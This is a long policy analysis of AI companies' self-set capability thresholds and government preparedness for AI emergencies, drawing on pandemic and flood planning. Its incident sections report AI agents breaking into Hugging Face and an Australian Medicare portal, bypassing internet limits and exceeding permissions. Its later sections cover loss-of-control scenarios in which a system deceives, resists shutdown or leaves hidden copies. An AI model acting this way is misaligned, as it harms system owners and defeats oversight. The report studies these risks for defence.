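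The draft influenza law is the clearest success from Cygnus. It gave the Coronavirus Act 2020 its initial framework, although the UK government says the powers in the draft proved insufficient. Government lawyers draft bills all the time, keeping a finished draft costs almost nothing, and nobody outside Whitehall had to change how they worked. The work to expand social care capacity needed continuing money and the cooperation of thousands of care providers, and it remained unfinished. The same board was responsible for both, so the draft law's low cost and the existing process for producing it may explain more of the difference than the quality of the follow-up.

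A named owner seems necessary but is far from enough. The actions from Exercise Alice had no owner, and several were never carried out. Louisiana's transport department owned the evacuation task in 2005 but made no plans for it. It had been responsible for only four months before Katrina, and nobody appears to have checked its progress. An owner should probably be one person who controls a budget and must report to somebody outside the department. The readiness board instead had two chairs from different departments, and the ministerial committee it reported to did not meet after February 2017.

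Deadlines are easy to set and to miss. When the readiness board missed its early 2018 deadline, ministers gave it another year. A deadline has more force if missing it automatically becomes public, which is the best argument for the published action plans that Hallett recommends. However, officials may write blander reports if they expect them to appear in a newspaper.

Funding also has to last through the next crisis. The inquiry heard that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had led the Cabinet Office to shift priorities, or more than two a year, so a plan that can only be finished in a year without emergencies will rarely be finished. A government could protect a small team by requiring a minister to sign an order before the team is moved to other work. The order would state which work would stop and when it would resume. A minister might well have signed one for Yellowhammer, but it would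 have shown, a year before the country needed the work on social care, that this work had stopped.

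## The thresholds AI companies set themselves, 2023 to 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have warned that those models could become dangerous, and they keep building them. They believe the warning at least as firmly as the officials who ran pandemic exercises believed theirs, but a company that slows down may lose customers to its rivals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both tried to decide in advance what they will do when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards.

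### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company states that it will have certain safeguards in place or stop work if a model reaches a given capability. The threshold works like the river level that released flood payments in Bangladesh, except that the company chooses it, measures whether a model has reached it and can change the rule. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place.

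The table shows one threshold each from the companies' current frameworks, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

| Part of the trigger | Anthropic: automated AI research | OpenAI: Critical cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The pace of AI progress | A model's ability to attack computer systems |
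| Threshold | Twice the pace expected without much help from AI, plausibly because AI is doing the research | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step |
| Action | Outside review of any heavily redacted risk report; a delay only in some competitive situations | Adequate safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

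Anthropic's "twice the pace" threshold is demanding. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, meeting it would take two years' progress, an 81-fold gain, in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

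OpenAI's lower level, High, requires adequate safeguards only before a system is released. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2 of the framework, added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". On 10 February it decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer included the commitment.

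Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It had also found that listing the exact safeguards for future models was too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

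Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and this promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every such competitor can make a strong case for safety, and its own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't have to.

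*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the lost pledge among the reasons to doubt what the company stands for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Those decisions are real evidence of good intentions, but they don't let anyone know what Anthropic will do next time, as the pledge was meant to.

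Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every rival did the same, on the grounds that one of them never will. The offer resembles a street where nobody leaves because every neighbour is waiting to see three others go first. Anthropic is right that a long pause by one company might achieve little. But it gave up the pledge before it had ever required such a pause, and a company that visibly stops may make it easier for the next one to stop.

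### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's cyber threshold had a more direct effect. Its models' scores in one type of hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach the High level.

In early August 2026, tests of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, showed large advances over a few days. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*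 (2026) shows that much of this work was still on hold on 18 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI then released Astra with its most advanced cyber functions restricted. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company gave selected, vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical-rated model built to find and exploit security flaws.

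The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI developed and sold the model, and delayed it by a few weeks. The release was consistent with the framework, which allows a Critical model if OpenAI itself decides that the safeguards are good enough.

### What set off each pause

The summer's other pauses followed three sets of incidents. In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

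The table lists the main pauses. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and reinforcement learning is a later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

| What stopped | Company | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet, July | OpenAI | Incident |
| Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks in summer | Anthropic | Probably the incidents disclosed in July |
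| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | OpenAI | Incident and early test results on Astra |
| Astra work that fell short of new security requirements, August | OpenAI | Test results, judged against a written threshold |
| Other training, testing and tool use for the most capable models, September | OpenAI | Incident |
| Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Test results |
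| Pretraining of the next model, from November to January | Anthropic | A stricter internal standard |

A written threshold was clearly decisive only for the Astra work, though one also contributed to the pause in reinforcement learning. Even for Astra, the threshold mostly determined which model needed the strictest protection. OpenAI had already written the security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

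*OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Astra took no part in that break-in. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the framework's highest level, so the models that did take part had not reached that level when they attacked another company. The threshold measured what a model could do, not whether a test environment could contain it, which was the immediate problem. OpenAI also says that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

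OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a company acting before any harm. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites it as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI based the decision on how the model behaved, and no published capability threshold appears to have forced it.

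These explanations come mostly from the companies. By September the companies were also under pressure from politicians and the press, which could have made a pause more attractive.

### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

The clearest test of Anthropic's research threshold came in November. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and risks, had spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

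That interval includes the threshold of 2, and a small change in the baseline can determine whether a company has crossed it. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 19. The ratio is 1.9, just short of the threshold. But the threshold is relative to progress without much help from AI, so if AI had contributed one of the earlier 10 points, the baseline would be 9 and the ratio 2.1. Two careful people could look at the same data and disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold, which is much less likely with a river gauge.

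METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

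METR published its findings on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's progress as a whole.

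If METR's suspicion about July is right, the announcement came almost four months late. Anthropic had warned investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. A threshold meant as an early warning is much less useful if the company recognises it only after another generation or two of models.

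Crossing the threshold did not automatically stop anything, but Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a 30 November essay in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new frontier models.

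The order of events suggests that the written threshold didn't cause the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed on 26 October, 15 days before it declared the threshold met. Knowing that the threshold was near may still have influenced the decision to delay.

### Whether self-set triggers are worth having

Companies can act on their own thresholds much faster than a legislature could. OpenAI issued a public warning and added new restrictions within days of getting surprising test results. A written threshold also lets outsiders dispute whether a company has crossed it. Because Anthropic had written one, METR could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed it. Without it, the dispute would have been about whether progress felt fast.

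Public goals may also get work done earlier. Anthropic aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method that was as good as its outside testers at finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. It says it finished in October 2026 (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). This is the company's assessment of its own work, but it published the deadline in advance.

The case against these thresholds is stronger where the indicator is vague or the threshold is very high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) criticised the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. OpenAI reached the Critical level about 16 months after publishing it, so it was reachable, but the Hugging Face break-in shows how much can go wrong below that level.

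Another weakness is that the companies measure themselves, and outside review only partly fixes this. Anthropic gave METR sensitive data and staff interviews, then redacted some of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help others accelerate AI development too. That defence is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on one group of reviewers whom the company invited.

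Nobody outside Anthropic can easily verify the pretraining delay either. Tech Trenches complains about this but concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so some delay probably did occur. For the same reason, investors may get more reliable information about these pauses than readers of a company blog do.

Competition affects where a company sets its threshold as well as whether it keeps to it. A company that pauses bears most of the cost, while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes mainly to everyone else. By the cost-loss rule, the company therefore has reason to wait for a higher probability of danger than the public would choose. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

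Companies' power to rewrite their own rules may be the most serious problem. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including five times between February and July 2026. Many changes were sensible, since nobody in 2023 knew how to measure automated research. The July revision specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. This has some logic, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But Anthropic made the change a week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold, and a rule that changes as a company approaches its limit is hard to trust. A company could reduce suspicion by letting stricter rules take effect immediately and looser ones only after six months.

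The best-designed trigger at either company is a small one that OpenAI introduced after the July break-in. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The trigger is well designed because it specifies an event, a deadline and who must respond, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. It has not said how often a team has had to stop.

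Under its newest rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The wait is easy to measure, but safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

One company's rule also doesn't bind the others. OpenAI now wants all leading developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies don't lose out commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

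## Preparing governments for AI emergencies: existing plans and what could carry over

When a company's own rules fail to contain an AI system, governments have to respond. They may face attacks by people using AI tools, an AI agent that breaks into a computer system without being asked to, or a loss of control, in which no one controls an AI system and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Governments have already dealt with the first two, but loss of control in this sense is still hypothetical.

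### What governments have adopted

China has gone furthest in its written plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance for companies that offer generative AI. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. China already uses these four phases for natural disasters and epidemics, so officials don't have to learn a new system.

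In February 2026, The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* called China's plan the only national one for an AI crisis. That may overstate what China has, since listing AI as a possible emergency doesn't settle who can order a company to switch off a model. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, write that China's AI rules still mainly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want regulators to make companies set capability thresholds in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done voluntarily.

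Elsewhere, the rules Zhang and colleagues describe mostly concern incident reporting. The European Union's voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. The table separates what four other governments have adopted from what they or others were still proposing in late 2026.

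| Place | Adopted | Proposed or being written |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI security in the national emergency plan; guidance for AI services | Compulsory capability thresholds (researchers' proposal) |
| California | Reports within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Power to halt a dangerous model at once |
| United Kingdom | Government testing of new models | Response plan for incidents involving AI agents; reporting of near misses |
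| Australia | General crisis and cyber plans | Compulsory incident reports, a regulator and possibly a new criminal offence |

The British response plan is at an early stage. In a ministerial statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government was taking "the first steps". A Cabinet Office press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), explains that the work is urgent because an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

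Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review on 10 November, but several only ask officials to consider or explore an idea. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

### What researchers have proposed

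A study for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. It also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Other researchers have since tried to fill these gaps.

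*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes watching for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission, and using warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen such behaviour only in tests. At level 3, several similar incidents have occurred in systems that people are using, and at level 5, control has broken down and harm is widespread.

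A shared scale would help officials in different departments discuss the same danger, but this one is hard to interpret. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in one case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. If any one is enough, a single agent that hid its actions could put the world at level 4, but if all are necessary, the scale would stay lower until harm was already common. The paper's summary also leaves concrete countermeasures to later publications, so a minister who hears that the level has risen from 2 to 3 still has to work out what to do.

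In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses what to do once control is lost. He recommends different responses to an accident and to an AI system that actively resists. For accidents, such as trading agents that drive each other into a spiral, he proposes circuit-breakers, automatic cut-outs that people can quickly reset, like the halts that stop trading when share prices plunge. For a system that resists, he proposes a series of steps that officials authorise one at a time, because an adversary could more easily plan around an automatic response.

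The steps progress from closer monitoring and isolation to shutting down networks and data centres, and finally to cutting power. After that, officials would have to remove the system before restoring service, since it might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines. Gruetzemacher does not explain how anyone would detect the incident in time. A government that combined his responses with the seven behaviours would still have to decide which behaviour justified which step.

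Two think tanks have focused on institutions. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends that the United States put one agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in charge of coordinating work on AI risks. It also recommends contingency plans, regular exercises with companies, and a review after each incident. Chatham House wants governments to draft international agreements and emergency powers before a crisis, and to set up direct lines between decision-makers in different countries. All these proposals rest on comparisons with other kinds of crisis.

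### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

An incident in Australia was an early, fairly harmless test for governments. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and ministers called the impact minor.

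Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 29 |
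| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, read the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the national cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 4 |

The 84 days in headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* run from the intrusion, on 18 June in American time, to the email. But for up to 54 of those days, nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government had noticed the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

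OpenAI then waited at least 29 days because, Kwon said, it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. The delay is an example of milling by an institution. Kwon now thinks it is better to notify people "even with partial information".

Services Australia also spent four days checking whether the flaw was real. It had a better excuse, since the inbox attracts hoaxes, but it could have taken the portal offline while it checked. The main users were researchers looking for aggregate figures, so a few days offline would have done little harm even if the report had been false. The agency knew what to do and had the authority to do it, and it took the portal offline the same day it confirmed the flaw.

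News travelled upwards more slowly. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, which was fair given the data involved but ignored that it was the first of its kind in Australia. The AI Safety Institute heard only after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had involved it and added that "we will get asked when they were advised". Seven months earlier, The Strategist had warned that Australia might treat AI incidents as ordinary cyber incidents and bring in the wrong people. The cyber team was the right one to fix the vulnerability, but the agent's behaviour also mattered to people outside that team because similar agents might have been breaking in elsewhere. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

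Some of the deadlines in force elsewhere would probably not have helped, even if they had applied. California's 24-hour limit would not have been relevant because nobody's life was in danger. The European five-day limit covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI could have argued that reading file names and statistics was not serious. Rules that depend on harm tend not to cover near misses, which are often the best warning of something worse.

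### A notification rule

PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, asked Australia's review to consider reporting thresholds, pathways and roles. A rule for intruding agents could look like this:

| Part | Invented rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | A company's AI agent gets into a computer system it had no permission to enter |
| Threshold | One credible record of this in the company's logs, whether or not anyone has found harm |
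| Duty-holder | A named incident officer at the company, who phones a government cyber desk that is staffed day and night |
| Deadline | 24 hours after anyone at the company first notes the record |
| First action | The desk phones the system's owner, who disconnects it within four hours unless a named manager writes down why not; the desk also tells the AI safety institute |

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 13 August, and the portal could have been offline that day, 33 days sooner. In the first report, OpenAI would only have to say which system the agent entered, when, and whether the agent might still have access. The company could send the rest later.

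The rule would not shorten the 54 days OpenAI took to notice. It might even lengthen such delays, because a company that searches its logs less carefully has less to report. So the rule should also require companies to search, and give some protection to those that report promptly. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to explore such protection. Searching can be expensive, though. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for similar incidents.

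Disconnecting within four hours suits a statistics portal but not a hospital's booking system. The hospital might do better to block the route the agent used and keep the rest of the system running. Each system's owner could choose the first action in advance, tell the cyber desk what it is, and provide a phone number that somebody answers at night.

### Four questions to ask of an AI emergency

The measures that help people escape floods and fires have usually worked where somebody could say what the protective action was, whether anyone could see the danger in time, who had the authority to act, and who would pay for a false alarm. The answers vary a great deal between AI emergencies.

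| Question | Website with a known flaw | Agent loose in other people's systems | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the action? | Take the site offline | Stop the agent and warn its targets | Disputed |
| Can anyone see it in time? | Yes, once somebody reports the flaw | Often not | Unknown |
| Who has authority? | The site's owner | The company, and perhaps the government where its computers are | Unclear, and probably several governments |
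| Who pays for a false alarm? | The site's users, a little | The company and its customers | Possibly everyone who relies on the network or power supply |

A measure that works for a flawed website may therefore do nothing about a loss of control over AI, and the assessments below depend on which emergency a government is preparing for.

### Messages and messengers

It is plausible that more complete messages would help when the action is easy to name. OpenAI's email described how its agent had got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing. But the passages that Information Age quotes don't tell the agency to take the portal offline, and the email called the problem a "security vulnerability", as hundreds of routine tip-offs might. An invented company could have written:

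> This is the incident officer at Alder AI. You can reach me at 555-0142, day or night. On 19 June one of our AI agents got into your Medicare statistics portal without permission and read non-public files. The flaw is probably still open. TAKE THE PORTAL OFFLINE NOW. We have found no sign that it read personal records, but we are still checking. We will phone again by noon tomorrow.

Still, a complete message would have waited in the same inbox for a day and a half. Clear guidance doesn't guarantee action either. In May 2026, Australia's government issued a mandatory advisory telling its agencies to defend against advanced AI by following the country's standard list of security measures, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Agencies had known about that list for years, but in 2023 only 25% of them rated themselves at the second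 of the three levels above the lowest across all eight measures, as TechRepublic's *Is Australia's Public Sector Ready for a Major Cyber Security Incident?* (2024) reports. They seem to have lacked money, staff or urgency more than instructions.

Officials also receive a lot of warnings. Australia's cyber agency issued more than 4,400 in a year, about 12 a day and 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. These went to many organisations, but if an agency gets several a week, the sender has to explain why each one is worth interrupting somebody's work.

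Warnings about loss of control are much harder to write well. On 29 November Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. It said that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, "though [we] remain highly uncertain" (quoted in Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns*, 2026). The wildfire alert could at least give a firm instruction, but experts on loss of control disagree about both the danger and what a government should do.

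Burnham heard from trusted messengers that same weekend, and they may well have moved him to act. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday and received the institute's letter on the Sunday. On the Monday he announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But hackers using AI tools had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions on the Friday, which would have focused his attention anyway.

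Setting up a committee is also not yet a protective action, and a trusted messenger doesn't make protective action any easier. The people who know most about advanced models tend to work for the companies that sell them, just as the engineer works for the leaking chemical plant. Government institutes that test models partly solve this problem, and the British one has more than 100 technical specialists. These institutes would be most useful for telling a minister that a reported danger is real. A better messenger alone probably wouldn't get a government to act, especially when ministers can find another expert who recommends waiting.

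### When other governments act first

Governments watch each other much as neighbours do. In October 2026 a flaw came to light in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and several governments temporarily closed their sites, according to Digi24's *„Inteligența artificială este aici. Nu putem da timpul înapoi*. Seeing other governments' sites go offline could have convinced a hesitant official that the danger was real. But the governments had all heard about the same flaw, so they might have acted at the same time without watching each other.

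Visible action by other governments plausibly encourages this sort of defence, because a government that closes its websites loses nothing if its neighbours do so too. It is doubtful whether such action also encourages governments to restrain AI companies. If one country halts its most advanced models, companies elsewhere may gain customers and catch up, which could give other countries a reason to carry on. A household that evacuates from a wildfire, by contrast, does not make staying more profitable for its neighbours. Few countries have leading AI companies to restrain in any case, and a halt announced by a country without any would not show the others that they could bear the losses.

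Reporting rules may spread more easily. Zhang and colleagues describe the European Union, California and New York as converging on similar requirements, but don't show that any of the three copied another. A country gives up little by adopting a reporting deadline, and companies that already report to one government can send the same notice to another.

### Exercises and simulated crises

The closest evidence that exercises help comes from the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham told MPs that officials had prepared for the scenario and followed a well-rehearsed plan. They took some online services down as a precaution, and the government says that pension and welfare payments were unaffected. This was the government's own account, given three days after the attack, while investigators were still at work. Departments have also practised responding to cyberattacks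 for years, and the attackers' AI tools made this one faster but didn't change what the defenders had to do.

Government bodies that have an emergency plan don't always practise it. In 2023, 82% of Australian government bodies had a plan for cyber incidents, and 69% of those said they had used or practised it at least every two years. In June 2024, auditors found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were "partially effective". Two years later, the agency was slow to read an email because staff checked that inbox once a day, a more ordinary problem than those a recovery plan covers.

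An exercise would have missed the problem with the inbox if it had begun with ministers already gathered around a table, as the British pandemic exercise began in week seven of an outbreak. A better exercise would begin with an unexplained email, sent at 2:42 on a Thursday morning to an address that the public can use, and measure how long it took to reach someone with the authority to act. Companies should take part as well. The Strategist notes that AI developers and data centre operators mostly don't know how Australia manages emergencies, and says they should not meet the officials for the first time during one.

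Exercises for AI emergencies would plausibly find faults, and governments might fix the cheap ones. The pandemic exercises give less reason to expect governments to pay for expensive fixes. Exercises are least informative about loss of control, because the scenario's writer has to guess how the AI system would behave.

No one has tested how living through a simulated AI disaster affects what officials do. The Institute for Security and Technology held two tabletop exercises to check whether policymakers understood loss of control, and concluded that there was a real gap in knowledge. Chatham House says its scenario exercises have pushed participants to think about the wider consequences of their choices. Neither organisation reports whether participants acted differently afterwards. Officials might leave an AI simulation impressed and go back to their usual work, as people seem to have done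 after the virtual flood in Amsterdam.

Real incidents seem to move governments further. Australia's prime minister announced a review on 24 September and accepted its recommendations 47 days later. But a mild incident can also mislead, as the 2009 influenza pandemic did in Britain. Ministers who remember the Medicare breach may expect the next intruding agent to read a few statistics and stop. A simulation could help by showing them several versions of the next incident, including one in which the agent reaches something important and nobody from the company calls.

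### Triggers, powers and money

Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers are triggers agreed in advance, and he thinks companies and regulators could install them now without much political difficulty. They would work best where the indicator is an event that a machine can recognise, such as an agent contacting an address outside its permitted network, because nobody has to agree on what the agent intended. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for likely breaches already works roughly like this inside the company.

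It is doubtful that triggers based on how dangerous a model has become would work. Measuring a river doesn't change its level, but Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Governments also depend on companies for most of the measurements. The disagreement over Anthropic's research threshold would probably have been sharper if crossing it had meant shutting down a business.

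Someone must also have the power to act on a trigger. On 16 November a report for California's governor proposed letting state officials halt an AI model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before any court review, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate what happened each time. The legislature would first have to approve the proposal.

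California is unusually well placed to use such a power because several leading AI companies are based there. Australia could not have used one against the Medicare agent, because OpenAI was running an internal model in another country. The most the Australian government could do was close its own portal and call OpenAI in San Francisco. A government without AI companies therefore gains less from emergency powers than from a way to quickly reach a government that has such companies. The direct lines that Chatham House recommends would provide this.

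The cost of a false alarm depends on how much officials have to shut down. Suppose that halting one model costs society 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000. Under the cost-loss rule, a government should act if it puts the chance of disaster above 1%. If the only way to stop the system is to cut off a region's power, at a cost of 500, the threshold rises to 50%, and by the time officials are that sure, it may be too late to prevent the disaster.

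Preparation can lower that threshold. If backup generators and food stocks halved the harm from the power cut, the government could act at 25%. Gruetzemacher also argues, without giving numbers, that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know people will get through it. He therefore wants governments to invest in food, medicine and power supplies beforehand. This is one of the more persuasive proposals, partly because those investments would also help in a storm or a conventional cyberattack.

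Money could help with smaller false alarms too. If an official orders a company to halt a model for a week, and the company turns out to have been right that the model was safe, it has lost revenue through no fault of its own and its customers have lost a service. A government fund that covered part of these losses, under rules fixed in advance, would make officials less afraid to act on incomplete evidence and give companies less reason to fight the order in court. The flood payments in Bangladesh also drew on money set aside in advance. But a large AI company might lose hundreds of millions of dollars a week, and voters may not want to compensate it.

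Drafting powers and agreements ahead of time costs much less. Chatham House's main example is an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. A full draft existed years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, so they could move quickly once they agreed on the aim. Britain's draft influenza law served the same purpose in 2020, though its powers were insufficient. A draft AI emergency law could plausibly save weeks, but it may be harder to write than the Kigali Amendment, whose negotiators knew which gases to cover and how to measure them.

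### Emergencies without a river gauge

The most serious objection to this planning is that an AI emergency, unlike a flood, may have no agreed signs by which to recognise it. Officials looking at a failing payment system might be seeing a software fault, a foreign attack or an AI agent pursuing some task, and they could spend the first day arguing about which. Some emergencies would not look like a computer incident. The Strategist gives the example of a model that guides someone through making a biological weapon, where no one has broken into a computer system.

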